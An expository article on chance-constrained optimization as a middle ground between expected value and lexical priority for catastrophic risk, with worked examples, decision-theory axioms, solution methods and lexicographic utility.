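# Chance-constrained optimization as a compromise between lexical priority and expected value

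## Three ways to weigh benefit against a small chance of catastrophe

In chance-constrained optimization, the decision-maker sets an upper limit on the probability of some bad event, discards every option that exceeds it, and takes the most beneficial option that remains. Regulators already use such limits. United States aviation rules cap the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour, and Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Both figures appear in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

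Ethicists and decision theorists have long asked how much benefit, if any, can justify a small chance of catastrophe. Under expected value, a catastrophe has a finite negative value, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any risk of it. Under lexical priority, avoiding catastrophe comes first, and no benefit can justify even a slight increase in its probability. Chance-constrained optimization lies between the two, because differences in risk below a set limit don't affect the choice, but no benefit can justify exceeding that limit.

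### The decision and the rules

Suppose that each option has an expected benefit, b, and a probability of catastrophe, p. The catastrophe is one particular outcome, such as a reactor meltdown or human extinction, and it either happens or does not. An option with p equal to zero would make the problem easy, but such options are rare. Even driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, and plausibly everything a person does carries some such risk. A flat ban on risking catastrophe would therefore leave nothing to choose. The decision-maker needs a way to compare risks, and the three rules compare them as follows:

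- Expected value: choose the option with the largest b − pL, where L is the catastrophe loss, a finite number in the same units as the benefit.
- Lexical priority: choose the option with the smallest p, and look at b only to break a tie.
- Chance constraint: choose the option with the largest b among those with p ≤ α, where α is the cap, the highest probability of catastrophe that an allowed option may carry.

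Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The same encyclopedia entry illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can prescribe drug A, B or C. Drug A brings a partial cure. Of B and C, one cures completely and the other kills, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If the partial cure is worth 90, the full cure 100 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. The doctor should prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three drugs. Philosophers and economists usually call these numbers utilities, and their average expected utility, because the scale need not match money or any physical quantity.

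### A worked example

A developer has built a new technology and must decide how widely to release it. Holding it back is the safest choice but still carries some risk, because somebody could steal the technology or lose control of it in the laboratory. The probability of catastrophe is capped at 0.10%, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000 units of benefit.

| Option | Benefit (b) | Probability of catastrophe (p) | Expected loss (pL) | b − pL | Within the cap? |
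|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0.01% | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Limited | 40 | 0.05% | 5 | 35 | Yes |
| Staged | 70 | 0.09% | 9 | 61 | Yes |
| Full | 100 | 0.30% | 30 | 70 | No |

Maximizing expected value selects Full, which scores 70 against 61 for Staged. The chance constraint rules out Full, whose risk is three times the cap, and selects Staged, which has the greatest benefit of the remaining options. Lexical priority selects Hold, which has the lowest risk, at 0.01%.

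The option with the highest expected value depends heavily on L, the loss assigned to a catastrophe. Moving from Staged to Full adds 30 units of benefit and 0.21 percentage points of risk, so the two tie when 0.0021 × L = 30, or L is about 14,300. Expected value favours Full below that figure, Staged from there to 75,000, Limited from 75,000 to 100,000, and Hold above 100,000.

Under lexical priority, the developer must choose Hold even if the benefit of Limited rises from 40 to 40 million or its risk falls from 0.05% to 0.0101%. Benefit would matter only if Limited carried exactly the same risk as Hold.

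Under the chance constraint, the developer chooses Limited at a cap of 0.05% and Full at a cap of 0.30%. The choice does not depend on L. This is a large part of the rule's practical appeal, because a regulator can set a cap without first agreeing on how large a loss to assign to an extinction or a meltdown.

### Why look for a compromise

People who distrust expected value in this setting worry about how much risk it can justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models a society that can use advanced AI to raise consumption by 10% a year, but with a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones describes the risk figures as made up and uses them to see how the trade-off behaves. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way reaches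 one in three. At an annual risk of 2%, the best plan is never to start. With the annual risk back at 1% and a risk aversion coefficient of 2, under which extra consumption soon adds very little welfare, the best plan is to run the AI for only 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates the highest chance p of immediate extinction that a benevolent planner would tolerate. Let W₀ be welfare without AI that can take over economic decisions, and W₁ welfare if such AI arrives and serves human interests. Extinction has zero welfare. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p)W₁ = W₀, so the highest tolerable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁. With AI-driven growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, this risk is about 45% at a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% at 1.5, and roughly one in 87,000 at 2. At a risk aversion of 0.7, W₁ is infinite, and the planner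 accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

A defender of expected value can fairly blame these results on the inputs rather than the rule. Someone who finds a one-in-three chance of extinction monstrous should put a higher value on survival, which will change the result. But this means the verdict swings from near-total caution to near-total recklessness depending on a parameter that nobody can measure with confidence, at least where the survival of humanity is concerned. Growiec and Prettner themselves doubt that individual attitudes to risk carry over to extinction. A large enough benefit can also outweigh any finite loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers AI far beyond human ability from the standpoint of people already alive, who will otherwise die of something else, and concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".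 He cautions in the forum version that an all-things-considered verdict on the best timing would have to include other important factors.

Lexical priority rules out all such trade-offs. It rests on the view that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes a version of this view to Aldred. In the example, the developer gives up 40 units of benefit to avoid 0.04 percentage points of risk, which may be sensible, but would also have to give them up to avoid a billionth of a percentage point. When every option carries some risk, the options nearly always differ at least slightly in how much, so benefit would almost never affect a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty describes the approach as "implausibly fanatical" for this reason.

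A cap on the probability of catastrophe seems to avoid both difficulties. The developer can pursue benefit without treating a 0.01% risk as vastly different from a 0.05% risk, and no promised gain, however large, can justify a 30% chance of catastrophe. Some moral philosophers have, for similar reasons, proposed a probability threshold for absolute prohibitions, such as the prohibition on killing an innocent person.

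### Lotteries, independence and continuity

Decision theorists study rules like these by examining preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Staged, for example, is a lottery with a 0.09% chance of catastrophe and a 99.91% chance of avoiding it. The outcomes of a lottery can also be other lotteries. Two conditions on preferences among lotteries, called axioms, distinguish the three rules.

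Under the independence axiom, a preference between two options should not change when each is mixed with the same third option at the same probability. Suppose a traveller prefers a train journey to a coach journey. A friend offers to toss a coin. On heads the traveller stays at home, and on tails they take whichever transport they named in advance. According to the axiom, the traveller should still name the train, because heads leads to the same result either way. This holds whatever the probability of heads, so long as tails remains possible.

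Reasonable people do violate independence. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a 66% chance of $2,400 has been replaced by a 66% chance of nothing in both options. Independence implies that this shared change should not affect which option people prefer. People who switch often explain that giving up a sure thing feels different, and theorists disagree about whether switching is a mistake.

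Under the continuity axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. In an example from the same entry, a tourist likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The tourist should regard some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam as just as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that gamble gives a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the tourist's scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Continuity thus supplies the numbers that an expected-utility calculation needs.

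The continuity axiom seems harmless when the outcomes are holidays and much less so when the worst outcome is a disaster. Many people say that no gamble between gaining $10 and dying could be worth taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and so accept a tiny chance of death for a small reward. The example is a strong objection to anyone who claims never to make such a trade. It is weaker as an argument that refusing the trade is always irrational, since people can do things out of habit that they would not endorse on reflection, and since one person's death is different from everyone's.

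John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any complete and transitive preference ordering that satisfies independence and continuity corresponds to maximizing some expected utility. (Complete means that the person can rank any two lotteries, and transitive means that the rankings never run in a circle.) Lexical priority satisfies independence but not continuity, because any chance of catastrophe, however small, makes a gamble worse than an option without one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner that describes such preferences with lists of numbers in order of priority.

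The chance-constrained rule breaks both axioms. It breaks continuity, for example, in a choice between a certain benefit of 70 and a gamble that yields either a benefit of 100 or a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.10% or less, the rule allows the gamble and prefers it, because its expected benefit is at least 99.9. Above 0.10%, the rule excludes the gamble, so there is no probability at which the two options are equally good.

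The failure of independence is easier to miss. The developer chooses Staged over Full. Suppose a random draw then decides whether the developer may release at all, with a one-in-four chance of release and Hold otherwise. Committing in advance to Full gives an expected benefit of 25 and a probability of catastrophe of 0.25 × 0.30% + 0.75 × 0.01% = 0.0825%. Committing to Staged gives 17.5 and 0.03%. Both plans fit under the cap, so the developer should commit to Full, although the draw does not make a Full release safer. If the draw permits a release, the developer must carry out an option that the rule prohibited before the draw was added. Expected value and lexical priority both avoid this reversal. With L at 10,000, expected value favours Full with or without the draw, and lexical priority favours Staged over Full with or without it.

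### Where the rules come apart

The reversal suggests that a cap can give odd results even when the probabilities are exact and the developer decides only once. Three kinds of situation show how serious this problem is.

A chance constraint can react sharply to a small change in estimated risk when an option is close to the cap. Staged, with a 0.09% chance of catastrophe, passes. If a new assessment raised that to 0.101%, the developer would have to fall back on Limited and lose 30 units of benefit, even though the expected value of Staged would fall only from 61 to 59.9. The rule therefore needs some justification for where the cap is set, and it also gives people a motive to shade their estimates.

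The probability estimates are often the weak point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes decisions under risk, where the probabilities are available, from decisions under uncertainty, where the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but has only partial or imprecise probabilities, or none. Decisions about the catastrophes that people most want to cap are usually closer to the second kind. Growiec and Prettner list expert estimates of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and these run from below 0.01% to above 95%. Even if the developer's analysts put the probability of catastrophe under Staged in a much narrower range, from 0.04% to 0.20%, the chance constraint allows the option on some of their estimates and forbids it on others. At L = 10,000, Staged's expected value ranges from 50 to 66, which is above Limited and below Full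 throughout.

A cap on the risk of each decision also does not limit the total risk over repeated decisions. Ten Staged releases, each with an independent 0.09% chance of catastrophe, have a combined chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰, or about 0.90%. That is about nine times the cap, even though each release satisfies it. For a thousand releases, the combined chance is about 59%.

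## How a chance-constrained program works

### Origins in heating oil and farm income

Chance-constrained programming grew out of a planning model that Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds built in the 1950s for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the production, storage and delivery of heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the team first treated the problem as a game against nature and looked for the plan that did best against the worst weather. This seemed a poor model because it treated the weather as a malevolent opponent who could see the company's plans. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but demand in a cold enough winter could exceed anything it was able to supply, as had already happened several times. The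 team therefore wrote the policy as a constraint that had to hold with a specified high probability.

The heating-oil model appeared in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958), and the general method followed in Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). Economists were working out similar rules for people whose income might fall below some disastrous level, g. They called these safety-first rules, and Atwood, Watts and colleagues (1988), in *Incorporating Safety-First Constraints in Linear Programming Production Models*, set out the main ones:

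- Roy (1952): choose the plan with the smallest probability that income falls below g.
- Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*: choose the plan with the highest expected income among those that keep this probability within a limit.
- Kataoka (1963): fix the probability, and choose the plan with the highest g that income falls below no more often than that.

If the income shortfall is replaced by a catastrophe, the developer in the release example chooses Hold under Roy's rule, as under lexical priority. Under Telser's rule, which is a chance constraint, the developer chooses Staged. Kataoka's rule does not fit an all-or-nothing loss because there is no level to raise.

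*Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (Roumasset, 2023) explains why a farmer might single out one income level. A family that cannot pay its urgent debts may have to sell its water buffalo. Without the animal, the family may be unable to prepare its land and can then lose the right to farm it. A small further drop in income at that point does far more damage than the same drop in a good year.

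Engineers and planners now use chance constraints to limit blackouts, stock-outs and lost data packets. But during a dispute from 1974 to 1987 over how the method handles new information, *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) called it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

### The general form

Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, write the standard program as a minimization of cost. In terms of benefit, it reads:

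maximize b(x), subject to P(catastrophe given x) ≤ α and x ∈ X.

Here x is the decision, b(x) its expected benefit, and X the set of possible decisions. For the developer, X contains four options. For an oil company, x is a long list of quantities, one for each refinery, depot and month, and X contains every list that fits within the company's refining and storage capacity.

A program with several requirements can attach the probability to each requirement separately or to all of them jointly. Suppose an oil company supplies two cities, and each has a 95% chance of receiving enough. If shortages are independent, the chance that both receive enough is 0.95², or about 90%. It could be as high as 95% if the same cold spells cause both shortages. A joint constraint at 95% requires a 95% chance that both cities receive enough, so the company usually needs larger stocks.

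For a catastrophe, the joint form is usually the relevant one. If the developer faces a 0.06% chance of a catastrophic theft and a 0.06% chance of a catastrophic laboratory accident, each risk is below a separate cap of 0.10%, but the total is close to 0.12%. Capping each risk at 0.05% would guarantee a total of at most 0.10%, because the probability that at least one of two events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. But this can be needlessly strict, since risks of 0.08% and 0.01% would satisfy the joint cap even though the first exceeds its separate cap.

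### Turning a probability into an ordinary inequality

Standard optimization software cannot work directly with a statement about probability. In the simplest cases, an analyst can replace the statement with an ordinary inequality, called its deterministic equivalent.

Suppose that demand at a depot follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 thousand barrels and a standard deviation of 10. The company wants the smallest stock, x, that covers demand with a probability of at least 95%. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns demand into a standard normal variable, which stays below 1.645 in 95% of cases. The requirement P(demand ≤ x) ≥ 0.95 therefore becomes

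(x − 100) / 10 ≥ 1.645, or x ≥ 116.45.

The constraint is now a plain lower limit on the stock, with no probability in it. At 99% the limit is 123.3, and at 99.9% it is 130.9. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give the general version for a single constraint of this kind, in which the limit is the matching percentile of demand, whatever its distribution. At the very small probabilities typical of catastrophe caps, this percentile lies far out in the tail, where data are scarce and the calculated limit depends mostly on the assumption of a bell curve.

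The conversion takes more effort when the decision itself changes how uncertain the result is. In a small problem from Beasley's *OR-Notes*, the task is to minimize 5x + 6y while keeping a₁x + a₂y at 3 or more with a given probability, where a₁ and a₂ are random. One could read x and y as kilograms of two animal feeds, and a₁ and a₂ as their uncertain protein content. If both contents are independent and normal, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the total protein has a mean of x + y and a standard deviation of 0.2√(x² + y²). A 95% requirement then becomes

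x + y − 0.329√(x² + y²) ≥ 3,

where 0.329 is 1.645 × 0.2. With certain protein contents, the farmer would buy 3 kilograms of the cheaper feed for 15. Meeting the chance constraint with the cheaper feed alone costs about 22.4. The best plan uses about 2.6 kilograms of the cheaper feed and 1.4 of the dearer one, and costs 21.2. The farmer buys some of the dearer feed because errors in the two protein contents partly cancel.

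### Why the feasible set may not be convex

The feasible set contains the decisions that satisfy every constraint. It is convex if every point on a straight line between two feasible decisions is also feasible. With a convex set and a linear objective, a solver can keep moving to better nearby decisions until none remains, and the decision it ends on is the best overall. In a non-convex set, the solver may stop at a decision that is better than those nearby but far from the best.

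The feed problem has a convex feasible set because the requirement subtracts a positive multiple of the standard deviation. If the farmer required a probability below 50%, the multiple would be negative and the set would no longer be convex. *Convexity of chance constraints for elliptical and skewed distributions with copula structures* (2025) recounts the general result that, with normal coefficients, the set is convex exactly when the required probability is at least 50%. A cap on catastrophe easily meets this condition. The same paper describes a theorem by András Prékopa that covers many joint constraints, provided the logarithm of the probability density is concave, as it is for a normal distribution.

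Convexity often fails when the uncertain quantities take only a few values. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give an example with two uncertain demands that have nine possible pairs of values, where a plan must meet both demands with a probability of at least 60%. Supplying 0.75 of the first good and 1.25 of the second meets both demands 66% of the time, and supplying 0.5 and 1.5 meets them 70% of the time. The average of these plans, 0.625 and 1.375, meets them only 46% of the time. It supplies too little of the first good in some cases that the first plan covered, and too little of the second good in some cases that the second plan covered.

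Chance-constrained programs are NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. A common approach is to draw a sample of scenarios and let the plan fail in a limited number of them, with a yes-or-no variable for each scenario. Under a cap of 0.10%, a plan may fail in at most 10 of 10,000 scenarios. Because this count is small, the test is noisy, and a plan with a true risk of 0.15% would still pass in about 12% of such samples. Analysts can also replace the chance constraint with a stricter convex one, which is easier to solve but may rule out good plans. Robust versions guard against a mistaken distribution by requiring the plan to meet the cap under every distribution in a set.

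### The price implied by a cap

Economists often analyse a constraint by converting it into a price. The tool for this is the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier, λ:

b(x) − λ(p(x) − α).

The multiplier is the amount subtracted from the benefit per unit of probability of catastrophe. Suppose the developer can release the technology to n thousand users, for any n, with a benefit of 10√n and a probability of catastrophe of 0.001% × n. The cap of 0.10% limits the release to 100 thousand users. At that point, another thousand users would add about 0.5 to the benefit and 0.00001 to the probability, so this release is the best one when the multiplier is 0.5 / 0.00001, or 50,000.

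This multiplier is also the shadow price, the extra benefit per unit of probability added to the cap. Raising the cap from 0.10% to 0.11% allows 110 thousand users and increases the benefit by about 4.9. The estimate from the shadow price is 50,000 × 0.0001 = 5, which is slightly too high because it ignores that each new user adds slightly less benefit than the one before.

A developer who maximizes expected value with L at 50,000 would also choose 100 thousand users. If the benefit of every release doubles, the two rules give different answers. Under the cap, the release stays at 100 thousand users and the shadow price rises to 100,000. Under expected value, with L still at 50,000, the release grows to 400 thousand users and the risk to 0.40%. If instead the benefit stopped growing at 60 thousand users, the developer would stop there, at a risk of 0.06%. The cap would then be slack, meaning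 it would not affect the choice, and its shadow price would be zero.

With only four options, the 0.10% cap corresponds to a range of values of L. Expected value also picks Staged for any L between about 14,300 and 75,000. This range depends on the other options, and the table shows how it changes when Full becomes more attractive but its risk stays at 0.30%.

| Benefit of Full | L above which Staged beats Full | Values of L for which Staged is the best option | Choice under the cap |
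|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14,300 | 14,300 to 75,000 | Staged |
| 200 | 61,900 | 61,900 to 75,000 | Staged |
| 1,000 | 442,900 | None | Staged |

Once the benefit of Full passes 227.5, expected value never selects Staged, whatever the value of L, because any L high enough to reject Full also makes a safer option better than Staged. With a benefit of 1,000, for example, expected value selects Full up to an L of about 345,000 and Hold above that. A developer who follows the cap still chooses Staged, however large the benefit of Full is.

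A cap therefore acts like a penalty on risk only at the margin where it binds. Risk below the cap does not count against an option, and no benefit can justify exceeding the cap. With four separate options, even the shadow price is strictly zero, because raising the cap from 0.10% to 0.11% admits no new option. The developer gains only when the cap reaches 0.30%.

### Mixing options

If the developer can choose by lottery, it can use the 0.01 percentage points of the cap that Staged leaves unused. Releasing in full with a probability of about 4.8%, and in stages otherwise, raises the total risk to the cap of 0.10% and the expected benefit to 71.4, which is higher than that of any single option the cap allows.

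Once mixing is possible, the shadow price is about 14,300, which is the benefit gained per unit of added risk when moving from Staged towards Full. The shadow price alone does not determine the developer's choice. When L equals it, Staged, Full and every mixture of the two have the same expected value, so only the cap determines the proportions.

Mixing can also show that a permitted option is a poor one. If Limited offered a benefit of 30 instead of 40, a developer with a cap of 0.05% would still choose it over Hold. Yet a coin toss between Hold and Staged carries the same 0.05% risk and has an expected benefit of 35, and no value of L would make Limited the best option. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, found the same weakness in investment, using an example of three portfolios with ruin probabilities of 35%, 55% and 75%, and expected wealth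 of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. A cap of 55% selects the middle portfolio, but a coin toss between the other two has the same ruin probability and an expected wealth of about 1.005.

It is unclear whether the developer should accept these lotteries. A draw that selects Full exposes the world to a 0.30% risk, and the earlier 95% chance of a different result does not make that release any safer. Anyone who objects to running a 0.30% risk should apply the cap to the option carried out, which rules out the mixture. The lottery is acceptable only if the cap applies to the whole procedure, including the draw.

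Applying the cap to the whole procedure also causes the violation of independence in which a one-in-four chance of release led the developer to prefer Full to Staged. With a 90% chance of Hold, the developer again prefers the Full mixture. Its expected benefit is 10, compared with 7 for the Staged mixture, and its risk is only 0.039%. The same reversal happens whenever the chance of a release is below about 31%, the chance at which the Full mixture's risk reaches the 0.10% cap.

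Arzac, who credits an earlier observation by the economist Karl Borch, concludes that no utility function can represent the preferences of someone with a fixed cap. He proposes calculating the best portfolio for every possible cap, discarding those that a mixture beats, and letting the investor choose from the rest by weighing wealth against the probability of ruin. This restores consistency but gives up the fixed cap. Arzac also shows that no mixture beats a capped choice if returns are jointly normal and average wealth exceeds the survival level.

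### Variants of the rule

If every option exceeds the cap, a plain chance constraint gives no answer. Roumasset's version, lexicographic safety first, scores each option's safety as 1 − max(α, p) and compares benefits only when the safety scores tie. Safety therefore has lexical priority among options above the cap, while only benefit matters among options that meet it. Hold, Limited and Staged all score 99.90%, so Staged wins on benefit. If some outside danger added 0.10 percentage points to the risk of every option, none would meet the cap, and the developer would choose Hold, the least risky. The developer would then give up 70 units of benefit to avoid 0.08 percentage points of risk, although the same difference in risk had not affected the choice before the outside danger appeared.

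Another variant keeps the cap but maximizes b − pL, so that risk below the cap also counts against an option. Suppose a fifth option offers a benefit of 70.5 at a risk of 0.10%. Under a plain chance constraint, the developer would choose it over Staged, accepting 0.01 percentage points more risk for half a unit more benefit. With L at 10,000, the new option scores 60.5 and Staged scores 61, so the developer stays with Staged. The developer must now choose an L, but an inaccurate L matters less than it would under expected value, because the cap still rules out Full if L is too low. An L above 14,300 would make the cap redundant for the original four options. Arzac's investor uses the same formula without the cap. Arzac relies on a result by the economist Harry Markowitz, who showed that anyone who cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and who accepts the axioms of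 expected utility, must rank portfolios by expected wealth minus a fixed penalty times that probability.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, often cap an expected cost instead of a probability. They typically use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and each action's effects depend only on the current state. A constrained Markov decision process adds limits on the expected total of other quantities, such as damage or energy use. If the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of catastrophe, so the two kinds of cap are equivalent. They differ when harms vary in size. A 50% chance of one death and a 0.05% chance of a thousand deaths have the same expected cost, but only the second risks a mass disaster.

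Randomizing matters here too, as in a two-state example from Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). An agent starts on the left or the right and takes one step. On the right it earns one unit of reward and one of safety. On the left it can stay and earn nothing, or move, which earns one unit of reward and loses one of safety. The expected safety score must not be negative. If the agent starts on the left 75% of the time, always moving from there breaks the limit, and never moving gives an expected reward of 0.25. Moving on a third of those starts meets the limit exactly and raises the expected reward to 0.5. The best choice on the left also depends on how likely the agent was to start there. It should always move if it starts there half the time, but never if it always starts there.

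Szepesvári adds that it can be hard to get people to accept randomization, because it raises questions of accountability when chance determines what a customer sees or what a car does. Ruling it out makes the problem harder to solve, since checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, whereas the version with randomization reduces to a linear program. Shakerinava and colleagues trace these complications to the failure of independence, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) demonstrates with a reversal like the one between Full and Staged. They prove that under lexical priority, which satisfies independence, some non-random policy is best from every starting state if future rewards are discounted.

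A limit on value-at-risk, a common measure in finance, is a chance constraint on losses above a certain size. A limit on conditional value-at-risk caps the average loss across a fixed share of the worst outcomes, here the worst 0.10%. For Staged, nine tenths of those outcomes are catastrophes, so with a catastrophe loss of 10,000 the average is 9,000. It is 5,000 for Limited and 10,000 for Full. When the loss is all-or-nothing, as here, a limit of 9,000 has the same effect as a probability cap of 0.09%. When losses vary, a 0.09% chance of a million deaths has a higher conditional value-at-risk than a 0.09% chance of a hundred, but the two are equivalent under a chance constraint on "at least a hundred deaths".

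Atwood and colleagues wanted a convex substitute for Telser's rule, and their condition amounts to requiring that average income in the worst cases stay above the goal. They applied it to a vegetable farm with an income goal of $60,000 and a permitted failure rate of 25%. The most profitable mix of crops earns $77,996 on average and misses the goal one time in six, so it already satisfies Telser's rule. The stricter condition instead selects a mix that earns $66,002 on average and misses the goal just as often. Atwood and colleagues regard this as excessive caution, and it is for a farmer who cares only about the failure rate. A farmer who also cares how far income falls in a bad year might think the stricter condition is worth losing about $12,000 in average income.

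## Lexicographic expected utility and infinitely weighted catastrophes

Lexical priority violates the continuity axiom but keeps independence, whereas a chance constraint violates both. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that a person who gives up only continuity still maximizes an average, but one that is a list of numbers compared in order.

### Hausner's theorem

Suppose that each outcome has a list of numbers, (u₁, u₂, …), instead of a single utility. A lottery's list is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' lists, entry by entry. Lexicographic order compares two lotteries at the first entry where their lists differ, and the lottery with the larger number there is better. Under Hausner's theorem, as Shakerinava and colleagues state it, preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence if and only if lists of this kind represent them. If the preferences also satisfy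 continuity, one number is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Such preferences need not involve a catastrophe. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, describes someone who prefers the gamble with the higher average payout and breaks ties by choosing the one with less spread. This person prefers a certain $10 to an even chance of $0 or $20, which has the same average but more spread. They prefer an even chance of $0 or $20.02 to the certain $10, however, because its average is one cent higher. We can represent these preferences by giving each gamble a pair of numbers, the average payout and minus the average squared payout, and comparing the second numbers only when the first are equal. The pairs are (10, −100) for the certain $10, (10, −200) for the $20 gamble and about (10.01, −200.4) for the $20.02 gamble.

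The theorem does not fix the length of the list. Nakamura points out that Hausner's axioms can require infinitely many numbers, although a finite list is enough when the lotteries involve a finite number of outcomes. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives the levels of the list more directly, by sorting the intervals between better and worse lotteries into classes. Nakamura adds a condition that caps the list at n numbers, in effect by limiting how many times in a row value can drop to an infinitely smaller scale. Someone who thinks only one outcome is infinitely bad needs two numbers. Someone who ranks extinction infinitely below a single death, and a single death infinitely below a lost dollar, needs three.

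### One infinitely bad outcome

Shakerinava and colleagues derive the two-number case from an axiom they call Safety First, in which one outcome is unsafe and all others are safe. For any lotteries p and q over safe outcomes and any probability ε > 0, a lottery that gives the unsafe outcome with probability ε and p otherwise is worse than q. This is much stricter than the farmers' safety-first rules, because it applies however small ε is and however much better p is than q.

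Safety First contradicts continuity. Given a certain benefit of 100, a certain benefit of 70, and a catastrophe, continuity requires some gamble between the 100 and the catastrophe to be exactly as good as the 70. Under Safety First, every gamble with a positive chance of catastrophe is worse than the 70. With no chance of catastrophe, the gamble is just the benefit of 100, which is better than the 70, so no gamble is exactly as good as the 70. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore assume continuity only for comparisons among safe outcomes.

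Independence extends Safety First to comparisons between options that both risk catastrophe. Suppose Hold has a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and Limited has 0.05%. Independence lets the developer cancel the 0.01% chance they share. The rest of Hold is then certain to be safe, while the rest of Limited still has about a 0.04% chance of catastrophe, so by Safety First Limited is worse. The same reasoning applies to any two options with different risks. If the risks are equal, the cancellation removes the catastrophe altogether and leaves a comparison of safe outcomes.

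Under these assumptions, the utility of each outcome is a pair of numbers. The unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary benefit. The expected utility of a lottery is also a pair. The first number, the safety score, is minus the probability of catastrophe. The second, the benefit score, is the average benefit with a catastrophe counted as zero. For example, a lottery with a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, a one-in-two chance of a benefit of 60 and a one-in-six chance of a benefit of 30 has expected utility (−1/3, 35).

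Counting a catastrophe as zero benefit gives the same ranking as any other finite number would. If the unsafe outcome had utility (−1, −L), each option's benefit score would fall by L times its probability of catastrophe. Benefit scores matter only when two options have the same probability of catastrophe, and then both scores fall by the same amount. Lexical priority, like a chance constraint, therefore doesn't require anyone to agree on L.

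### Infinity, vectors and infinitesimals

No single real-valued score can rank options first by their probability of catastrophe and then by their benefit. If one did, then at each probability of catastrophe, an option with a benefit of 1 would score higher than an option with a benefit of 0, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different probabilities could not overlap, because both options at a lower probability must score higher than both options at a higher one. Every gap contains a rational number, so each probability would need its own rational number. This is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers.

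The obvious alternative to lexicographic utility vectors is to assign a catastrophe a value of minus infinity. Smith (2025) illustrates the problem with this in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, using a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs all cure the disease, but they trigger a fatal reaction with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. Minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected utility and the rule permits the doctor to give any of them. With utility vectors, the drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), while leaving the patient untreated scores (−1, 0). The doctor must therefore choose the safest drug.

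Smith also reads the vectors differently from the infinite version. On Smith's reading, a headache matters morally only once people have taken appropriate precautions against death, and a death need not be infinitely worse than a headache. The two readings lead to the same choices here, but Smith's leaves room to ask how much precaution is enough.

Mathematicians can also keep a single score by enlarging the number system. The real numbers are Archimedean, meaning that adding any positive number to itself enough times will exceed any other number. A non-Archimedean system, such as the hyperreal numbers, also contains infinitesimals, positive numbers so small that no finite number of copies adds up to 1. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove that a utility in some extension of the real numbers can represent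 any complete system of preferences that meets a coherence condition, similar to the rule that a bettor should not accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Their numbers are sums of powers of an infinitesimal ε, each multiplied by a real number. The largest power of ε at which the coefficients of two sums differ determines which sum is greater, so the order is lexicographic.

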